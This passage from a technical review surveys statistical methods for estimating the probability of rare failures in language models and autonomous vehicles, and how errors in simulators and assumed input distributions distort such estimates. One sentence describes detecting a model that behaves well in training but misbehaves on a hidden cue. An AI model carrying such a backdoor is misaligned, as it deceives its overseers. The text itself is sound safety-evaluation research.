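| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The Markov chain did best on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. But Wu and Hilton obtained all these figures after applying a correction fitted to other target tokens with known probabilities. An engineer estimating the probability of a single failure has no such set of known probabilities for fitting the correction.

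The input tokens were drawn independently, unlike those in real prompts. A single forbidden token is also easy to filter out, so the failures that matter are more likely to involve long responses or actions.

### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton's rival method doesn't look for failures at all. It runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records its *activations*, the internal numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. It then splits each activation vector into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b, scaled so that the two are uncorrelated. If a and b were also independent, any a could occur with any b. The n recorded inputs would then supply n² artificial ones:

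μ̂ = (1/n²) · (number of pairs (i, j) for which aᵢ + bⱼ gives the target token).

With n = 65,536, this makes 4.3 billion pairs. For each b, the values of a that give the target token form a single interval, so the program can sort the a's and quickly count those in the interval instead of testing every pair.

The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the failure. If both contribute equally and are normally distributed, the method needs only about 1/√μ samples. If the failure depends on one part alone, the method has no advantage over plain Monte Carlo. Its accuracy is also limited because it assumes the two parts are independent, which is only approximately true. As the number of samples grew much larger, the estimates improved at first but then levelled off at a lower accuracy than importance sampling.

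Extrapolation can estimate the probability of a failure even when a search cannot find an example of it. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code. Importance sampling, splitting and Markov chains would all return zero, but treating the output as random gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for any particular code. Wu and Hilton hope that better methods of this type could detect a model that behaves well in training and misbehaves only in response to a hidden cue.

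### Markov chains over responses

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, fix the prompt and move a Markov chain through the model's responses. They borrow *transition path sampling* from statistical physics. Each move cuts the current response at a random position and lets the model write a new ending. The chain samples from a tilted distribution,

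p_λ(y) = p(y) · exp(λ · f(y)) / Z(λ),

where f is a score and λ the strength of the bias. If the old and new responses have the same length and the model itself writes the ending, p cancels from the Metropolis–Hastings ratio:

r = exp(λ · (f(y′) − f(y))).

A cut near the start changes almost the whole response, while a late cut changes only a few words.

To recover μ, Dorman and colleagues run chains at several values λ₁ to λ_K and combine them by an extension of Bennett's bridge sampling to many distributions. If a share α_k of the samples comes from chain k, the weight of a response is

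w(y) = 1 / Σ_k [α_k · exp(λ_k · f(y)) / Z(λ_k)].

The constants Z(λ_k) are unknown, but each is also an average that can be estimated with these weights. This gives K equations in K unknowns, which can be solved by iteration. The estimates are consistent, and their error bars come from repeatedly resampling the data.

Dorman and colleagues demonstrate the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million weights that writes simple children's stories. They estimate how often it produces text that is very hard to read, as measured by a standard readability index, or responses with extremely high or low probability. Both properties have graded scores. The paper presents these examples as illustrations that need no expertise in AI safety.

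### Iterative Unalignment

The *Iterative Unalignment* paper learns a proposal instead. The proposal is a copy of the language model with slightly changed weights, which changes all the token probabilities together:

1. Copy the model and add a small set of trainable changes to its weights.
2. Draw 128 responses from the copy.
3. Adjust the changes to increase S − λR, where S is a *surrogate* for the failure and R measures how far the copy has moved from the original.
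4. Increase λ if the importance weights have become too uneven, and otherwise reduce it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Then freeze the copy, draw fresh responses, and average p/q over those that fail.

The surrogate has to indicate how close a run is to failure, even when the run is harmless, but it doesn't have to define the failure. If the failure is that an agent obtains extra permissions and then deletes data, the surrogate could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command. Because harmless runs also give useful values, training needs no examples of failure. However, if the surrogate doesn't account for one way of failing, the proposal will rarely produce that kind of failure.

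If a share r of the proposal's responses fail, the relative variance per run is

(1 − r)/r + χ²/r.

The first term is large when failures are still scarce. In the second, χ² measures how far the proposal distorts the relative proportions of failures, and is zero when these match the original model's. The penalty R is the reverse divergence D(q‖p), summed over the tokens, rather than χ² itself, because a batch of responses can easily miss the failures that dominate χ². A batch from q estimates R more reliably. Penalising R limits how much the proposal concentrates on failures already found, but cannot reveal the missing ones.

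The experiments cover 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model with 2.6 billion weights. In most of them, a given token appears in a response of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others require several tokens or a high score from a profanity classifier. The paper measures how many runs a method needs before 95% of its estimates are within a factor of ten of the true value.

For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token responses, plain Monte Carlo needed about 92 million runs on average and the learned proposal about 1,100. Including training, the learned proposal reduced computing time 949-fold for 50 tokens, 1,660-fold for 30 and 1,750-fold for 10. The reduction stayed above 800-fold at stricter accuracy targets. These figures are geometric means over ten events. Dividing plain Monte Carlo's average computing time at 50 tokens by the learned proposal's would give about 1,900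 instead of 949. One event out of ten with practically no gain would explain the difference.

With only 128 runs after training, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. This is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event, but not to compare two similar models.

The gain was smaller for combinations of tokens. It was 35-fold, including training, for three tokens in a fixed order (probability 1.25 × 10⁻⁶) and 11-fold for three tokens in any order (3.7 × 10⁻⁶). For the most common sequence, which appeared in 0.26% of responses, the method needed about 60 times as much computation as plain simulation because of training.

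The single-token events have reliable reference values because of a shortcut. Instead of waiting for token v to appear, one can add up its probability at every step of an ordinary response until it does:

μ = E_p[Σ p(v | x, y₁, …, y_{ℓ−1}) · 1{v has not yet appeared}].

Every response then contributes, even if the token never appears. About a million ordinary responses gave a relative error of 0.74% for an event with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. By the same arithmetic, about 5,600 would give 10%, so for these events the shortcut needs far fewer responses than the learned proposal, which took 38,400 to train. The learned proposal's 800-fold gain is only relative to counting occurrences. It is meant for failures that have no such shortcut, but its accuracy is harder to check for those.

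### A comparison with the Markov chain

The same paper tested Dorman and colleagues' method on five single-token events, using the surrogate as the score. Each estimate used 128,000 responses and, according to the paper, took 1.38 times as much compute as training a proposal and drawing 128 runs.

| True probability | Failing share, learned proposal | Estimate, learned proposal | Failing share, Markov chains | Estimate, Markov chains |
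|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 62% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 17% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.007% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 31% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 35% | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 26% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

The chains found no events with probability below about 10⁻⁵. The paper attributes this to their local moves, which have difficulty reaching isolated failures. It also notes that chains can miss every failure and still pass the R̂ check.

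The bias was also very weak. The score was an average over the ten steps, and λ never exceeded 1, so a response in which the target token was ten times as likely at every step was favored by at most a factor of ten. For the second event, the chains produced failures about six times as often as plain simulation. With the same amplification, they would be expected to produce about one instance of the third event, with roughly a one-in-four chance of producing none. The paper used the same values of λ for all events, so its result is evidence against this schedule, but chains with a stronger bias might do better.

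### Weighted ensembles

*Weighted ensemble* sampling avoids a new proposal altogether. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt it from molecular simulation. It is a form of splitting that restarts from saved states, and language models suit it well, since a saved state is simply the text so far. (An agent's files and accounts are harder to copy.)

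The program starts N responses with equal weights and pauses them at fixed checkpoints. At each one, it sorts the unfinished responses into bins according to how likely they seem to lead to failure. It then gives each bin about the same number of places and fills them with copies of the bin's responses, drawn in proportion to their weights. Promising but rare beginnings thus get more continuations. If a bin has total weight W and n places, each copy gets the weight W/n, so the expected total weight of the copies of response i is

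n · (wᵢ/W) · (W/n) = wᵢ.

Each beginning of a response keeps the same weight on average, so the final estimate, the total weight of the failing responses, is unbiased even if the bins are poorly chosen.

Poor bins increase the variance of the estimate. For example, a toxicity classifier's score is not very informative after only a few words. Liu and colleagues therefore group responses first by the language model's activations, which may already indicate how the text will continue, and later by the classifier's score.

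The test used a small story-writing model, with 14,336 samples per estimate and 40 repetitions. For one prompt, the probability of a toxic story was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The table compares the spread of the estimates with the spread given by the plain Monte Carlo formula. Both rival methods learn a proposal. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo learns a function that guides unfinished responses, and LMTailRisk steers the model's activations.

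| Method | Average estimate | Spread relative to μ | Efficiency relative to plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo (formula) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 237% | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 348% | 0.47 |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 300% | 0.62 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 386% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 565% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, best hybrid | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 161% | 2.16 |

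The best version was only about twice as efficient as plain simulation, and the error in a single estimate was still larger than the estimate itself. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the average of 40 estimates differed from the reference by only 4.2%. But that average has a standard error of about 25%, and the reference is based on 13 toxic stories in about a million, so the close agreement is partly luck.

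They also tested two larger models on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per estimate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the failures reported in the main results had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. At 2.6% and 3.8%, the spread of the estimates was no smaller than plain simulation would give. At 0.25%, it was less than half what plain simulation would give. That would mean a roughly fivefold gain, but this is very uncertain because there were only five repetitions.

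The hybrid versions have a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the runs. For another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the failure probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the old samples. The hybrid estimates were still within about 2% of the reference, while those from the two learned proposals were about 60% too low. A proposal trained for one kind of failure may almost never produce the others. However, the hybrid bins require the model's activations, which companies that sell access to a model may not provide.

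### SCARCE

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) constructs the missing score from examples of failing and safe cases. The method converts each example into a vector of activations and defines a score that increases toward the failing ones. The simplest version measures position along one line through the space of vectors. Subset simulation then raises the threshold on this score in the usual way.

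The average probability of misclassifying a randomly disturbed handwritten digit was 0.403%. Estimates from the five best learned scores averaged 0.402% to 0.403%, while subset simulation with a conventional score averaged 0.96%. Plain simulation, which can easily estimate the probability of failures this common, supplied the reference values.

The paper also proves a limit on overestimation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the running estimate never exceeds the probability of the level it has reached by a factor of 1/δ or more. For 95% confidence, that factor is 20. The proof assumes that the estimate for each level is not too high on average, and it places no limit on underestimates, which are the greater safety risk.

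For language models, Wang, Dong and colleagues estimate how often a safety classifier would flag a response in a population where a fraction η of users attack the model:

μ = η · P(failure | attack).

With η = 0.001 and attacks that succeed 5% to 25% of the time, μ is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The paper says plain Monte Carlo would need one to ten million runs. But η is an assumed constant, so only the success rate has to be measured, and 300 to 1,900 simulated attacks would be enough to estimate it to within 10%.

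The best score gave estimates within 2.6% of the reference values on average. Those references are themselves uncertain by about 28%, as the paper points out. The method also doesn't estimate the failure directly. It estimates the probability of a surrogate event A, a high score, and multiplies it by precision/recall from labelled data. *Precision* is the share of A that are real failures, and *recall* is the share of real failures that are in A. If the labelled data contain n_A cases of A, n_F failures, and n_AF cases of both, then

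precision/recall = (n_AF/n_A) / (n_AF/n_F) = n_F/n_A.

The correction thus already contains the number of failures in the labelled data. If those data resemble the cases behind the reference value, the corrected estimate will agree with that value almost regardless of how well the score identifies failures. A test on a different type of attack fits this explanation. The estimate was off by about 42% with the old correction. When Wang, Dong and colleagues recomputed the correction from labelled examples of the new attack, the error fell to 2.9%.

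## What the number refers to: the assumed environment and the simulator

Every method described so far estimates how often a system fails when a given simulator draws its disturbances from an assumed nominal distribution. If μ_real is the failure rate in actual operation, the error of an estimate has two parts:

μ̂ − μ_real = (μ̂ − μ) + (μ − μ_real).

More runs or a better proposal distribution reduce the sampling error, but not the error that comes from the nominal distribution and the simulator. For example, the verified MountainCar network began to fail only when its starting velocity was made random. With a language model, the engineer knows the probability of every token but still has to assume which prompts users will send.

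### Small errors in the nominal distribution

The drift example shows how much small errors matter. Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change | μ | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | |
| Each push moves the real vehicle 5% further than the simulated one | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2-fold |
| Neighbouring pushes have a correlation of 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9-fold |
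| Standard deviation of the pushes is 10% larger | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4-fold |
| Pushes have a mean of 0.1 instead of 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.3-fold |
| Standard deviation doubles in 1% of runs, such as those in storms | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.2-fold |

In the last row, the standard deviation over all runs rises by only 1.5%, but the 1% of runs in storms produce 88% of the failures. An engineer who fits a single normal distribution to all the data would miss most of the risk.

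Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model operating conditions separately in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*. The car in their model is always in one of eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection, driving fast, or having to brake for a hazard. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states. One transition occurred 2,870 times and another only twice. Under their assumption of exponential waiting times, the first estimated rate has a relative error of about 2% and the second about 71%. Other drivers may also react differently to an automated car than to a human driver, so its transition rates could differ from those in the recordings.

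### Why rarer failures are more sensitive

Suppose that the nominal distribution has a parameter θ, such as the standard deviation of the pushes. Differentiating the logarithm of μ gives

d/dθ log μ = (1/μ) · ∫ 1{f(τ) ≥ γ} · ∂p(τ)/∂θ dτ = E_{q*}[∂ log p(τ)/∂θ].

*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) starts from the identity that expresses the relative sensitivity of μ as an average over the failure distribution. A Markov chain that samples failures can therefore estimate this sensitivity, even though it cannot estimate μ.

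If every push has standard deviation θ, the derivative of log p at θ = 1 is Σx² − 25. In ordinary runs the squared pushes sum to 25 on average, so the derivative averages zero. In failing runs they sum to about 41.9 on average, so the derivative averages about 16.9, which is the sensitivity. A standard deviation 1% too small therefore makes the estimate of μ about 17% too low.

For a threshold z standard deviations from the mean, the sensitivity is about z² + 1. Since −log μ is roughly z²/2, the sensitivity grows almost in proportion to −log μ. In NASA's five-step aircraft problem, z is 6.7 and the sensitivity is 46. Increasing the standard deviation by 10% would raise the failure probability by a factor of 54, from 9.85 × 10⁻¹² to about 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

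Not every rare failure is this sensitive. Parking the vehicle in nine runs out of ten lowers μ tenfold but leaves the failure distribution, and therefore the sensitivity, unchanged. However, the greatest possible sensitivity always increases as the failure becomes rarer. Dupuis and colleagues derive an upper limit that depends only on the nominal distribution and the probability of the event, so computing it requires no examples of failure. For the standard deviation of the 25 pushes, the limit is about 47 for any event with a probability of at least 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

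The sensitivity also determines how much real data the engineer needs. A standard deviation estimated from n independent, normally distributed measurements has a relative error of about 1/√(2n). To keep the resulting error in μ to 10%, the engineer needs about 14,300 recorded pushes in the drift example and 106,000 in the aircraft problem. With 1,000 pushes, μ would be uncertain by nearly 40% in the drift example, however many simulations the engineer ran.

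### Reweighting stored runs

An engineer who doubts the nominal distribution can often test another one without simulating anything new. Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, reuse stored runs by changing their weights. For runs from a proposal q, the estimate under a new distribution p_new is

μ̂_new = (1/N) · Σ 1{f(τᵢ) ≥ γ} · p_new(τᵢ)/q(τᵢ).

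Lemaître and colleagues change the mean or variance of one input at a time and rank the inputs by how much the failure probability changes. For each change, they use the distribution closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to avoid altering anything else unnecessarily.

In the drift example, the 450 runs with a mean push of 0.8 are enough to estimate the failure probability when the standard deviation is 10% larger. The estimate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, with a relative error of about 12%. For larger increases, the estimate soon becomes unreliable. At 30%, the 24 directions that have no effect on the drift multiply the estimate's second moment by about 2,300, and once the increase reaches 41%, the variance is infinite.

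Reweighting also works only for changes to the disturbances. If the engineer corrects the vehicle's mass or the delay of its brakes, different trajectories fail, and the stored outcomes are no longer valid.

### Worst-case bounds

Another approach is to report the highest failure probability over a set of plausible distributions. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) uses all distributions within a *Wasserstein distance* δ of the nominal one. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that samples of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

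The worst case has a simple form. Let d(τ) be the distance from a trajectory's disturbances to the nearest failing ones, and choose u so that

E_p[d(τ)² · 1{d(τ) ≤ u}] = δ².

The highest failure probability in the set is then the nominal probability that d(τ) ≤ u. The worst distribution is the nominal one with its nearest misses moved just across the failure boundary until the allowed distance is used up.

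This is very pessimistic for rare failures. In the drift example, the set needs δ = 0.5 to include the 10% larger standard deviation. The worst-case failure probability is then about 6%, more than 400 times the 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ that the larger standard deviation would cause. As the distance r from the origin to the failure region grows, the nominal probability falls exponentially, but Ahn and colleagues prove that the worst case falls no faster than about δ²/r². With a threshold of 30 and δ = 0.1, the worst case is at least 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, while the nominal probability is about 10⁻⁹.

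Ahn and colleagues compute the bound by importance sampling, with a relative error that tends to zero as failures become rarer. The difficulty is therefore the size of the bound rather than the computation required. Their method also assumes normal disturbances and a convex failure region, so it does not apply to the two-sided drift problem.

A set defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence can also be pessimistic. If it is just large enough to include the same 10% change, its worst case is about 4%. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) uses Rényi divergences, which better capture uncertainty about extreme values. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (2023) allows only tails with a convex density. More knowledge tightens the bound. If the engineer is sure that the pushes are independent and normal with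 mean zero, and that their standard deviation is at most 10% too low, the worst case is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

### Errors in the simulator

The simulator can be wrong even if the disturbances are right. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, while one that is harder creates false alarms, leading engineers to look for faults that the real car does not have.

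Their survey covers 235 studies of this gap in driving tests. Most studies report some validation, but only 61 use more than one kind of measure, such as the accuracy of the simulated sensors together with the car's behaviour. Even those measurements do not show which discrepancies change a test's outcome. Photorealism may matter less for μ than a small error in braking distance. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, likewise find no rigorous method for translating a simulator's accuracy into a measurable safety risk.

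### Combining simulated and real trials

Real trials can correct a simulator's bias if the engineer repeats each of them in simulation. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this with *control variates*. Let F be the result of a real trial and G the result of its simulated copy. With n such pairs and k additional simulations G′, the estimate of the real average is

(1/n) · Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) · Σ βG′ⱼ.

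The second term is the simulator's prediction, scaled by β, and the first corrects it. With the best β, the variance is

(Var(F)/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(n + k)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results.

Luo and colleagues tested the method by estimating the average distance to the nearest other vehicle from 138 real drives through intersections, a simulated copy of each drive, and 781 additional simulations. The real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and adding the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. The same precision would have required 807 real drives without simulation. On a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the method gave almost no improvement. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62, which reduced the number of real trials needed from 200 to 145.

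In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used a related method on a robot arm. They needed 20–25% fewer real trials when the correlation was moderate, but no fewer when it was about zero. They also warn that confidence intervals based on control variates can contain the true value less often than stated, and their experiments suggest that adding simulations can make this worse.

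These experiments measured averages of ordinary performance, and Luo and colleagues explicitly leave out extreme risks. For rare failures, F and G would each be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Even with unlimited simulations, a relative error of 10% would then take about

n = (1 − ρ²) / (0.1² · μ)

real trials. If the simulator and reality fail equally often, ρ is roughly the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces in the matching run. In the drift example, a share of 90% would still require 600,000 real trials, and a share of 99.5% about 31,500. With 138 pairs, practically no run would fail in either world. The correction would be zero, and the estimate would simply be the simulator's own failure probability.

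Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling and bias correction work best when the simulator closely matches reality. Their alternative method weights each real trial by how strongly a group of varied simulators predicts that the trial's result will be above or below the running average. An inaccurate simulator can therefore still be useful, but because the estimate is a weighted average of real results, it remains zero until a real trial fails.

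### A commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, by researchers at Stanford and the company Torc Robotics, tests a commercial automated truck's planning software in simulation while another vehicle cuts in ahead. The disturbances are errors in the perceived position of that vehicle. Their nominal distribution is normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation that grows with distance. At 50 metres, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres.

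The researchers treat this distribution as an upper limit on the errors that the truck's specification allows, rather than fitting it to a real sensor. They argue that any sensor within the limit should be at least as safe, which holds only if smaller errors never make the planner behave worse. Real sensor errors may also persist from one moment to the next, whereas the search scores the error at each time step separately. In the drift example, a correlation of only 0.1 raises μ fourfold without making any single error larger.

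| Method | Evaluation runs | Share that collided |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |

The two search methods had each trained on 1,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing mostly produced variations of one very unlikely pattern of errors. The diffusion model's failures were more varied and much more likely under the noise model.

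The study found failures but did not estimate the failure probability, μ. The figures of 94.6% and 3.1% are how often the trained searches cause collisions, and the researchers did not use importance weights to convert them into estimates of μ. The only information about μ comes from the 2,000 clean runs, which give an upper bound of 0.15% at 95% confidence. That bound applies to one cut-in scenario with the assumed noise. The researchers also did not examine how well the simulated failures would carry over to a real truck.

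### Crashes that no controller could avoid

A search that controls other road users can always cause a crash, for instance by steering a car into the truck's path at the last moment. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) object that many such tests are physically impossible for the vehicle to pass, so controllers fail them unfairly. They propose restricting tests to situations where some feasible sequence of control actions could avoid a crash.

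The restriction makes sense when the purpose is to find faults in the controller. For a failure probability, leaving out unavoidable crashes would understate the danger to passengers. Correct importance weights already prevent far-fetched attacks from dominating the estimate. The engineer can therefore keep all crashes and report two parts:

μ = μ_avoidable + μ_unavoidable.

A better controller can reduce only the first part, but the second part can still show that the vehicle should drive more slowly or avoid certain roads.

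Whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on the moment at which the engineer judges it. In the truck study, the diffusion model caused nine collisions. The researchers classified four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², and attributed the other five to the planner. But on average, the required braking passed this limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. Almost any crash is unavoidable by then, including one that the controller caused by following too closely. A fairer definition would count a crash as unavoidable only if a capable controller could not have avoided it from the moment the other vehicle began to cut in. The definition would also have to specify whether that controller sees the true positions or the same noisy ones.

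### What practitioners said

The practitioners whom Song and colleagues consulted about driving tests had similar concerns. They considered one reviewed method highly valuable because it constructs the hardest situations a car can still handle. They were more doubtful about two reinforcement learning methods that search for violations of requirements, because the resulting traffic might be unrealistic. They generally preferred methods that learn the distribution of traffic from real data.

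Before the review, five practitioners rated the importance of twelve open questions on a five-point scale. The question of how to validate a simulator and manage its gap to reality scored 4.20, just behind the top two questions, which both scored 4.40 and were about testing driving systems that a single neural network controls end to end.

The company also faced practical obstacles. Many of its scenarios are recordings that its engineers cannot freely modify, which rules out both importance sampling and Markov chain Monte Carlo for those scenarios. Its infrastructure doesn't yet support arbitrary simulations on a large scale. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods. Of the 17 methods they discussed, only the one based on subset simulation was designed to estimate a failure probability.
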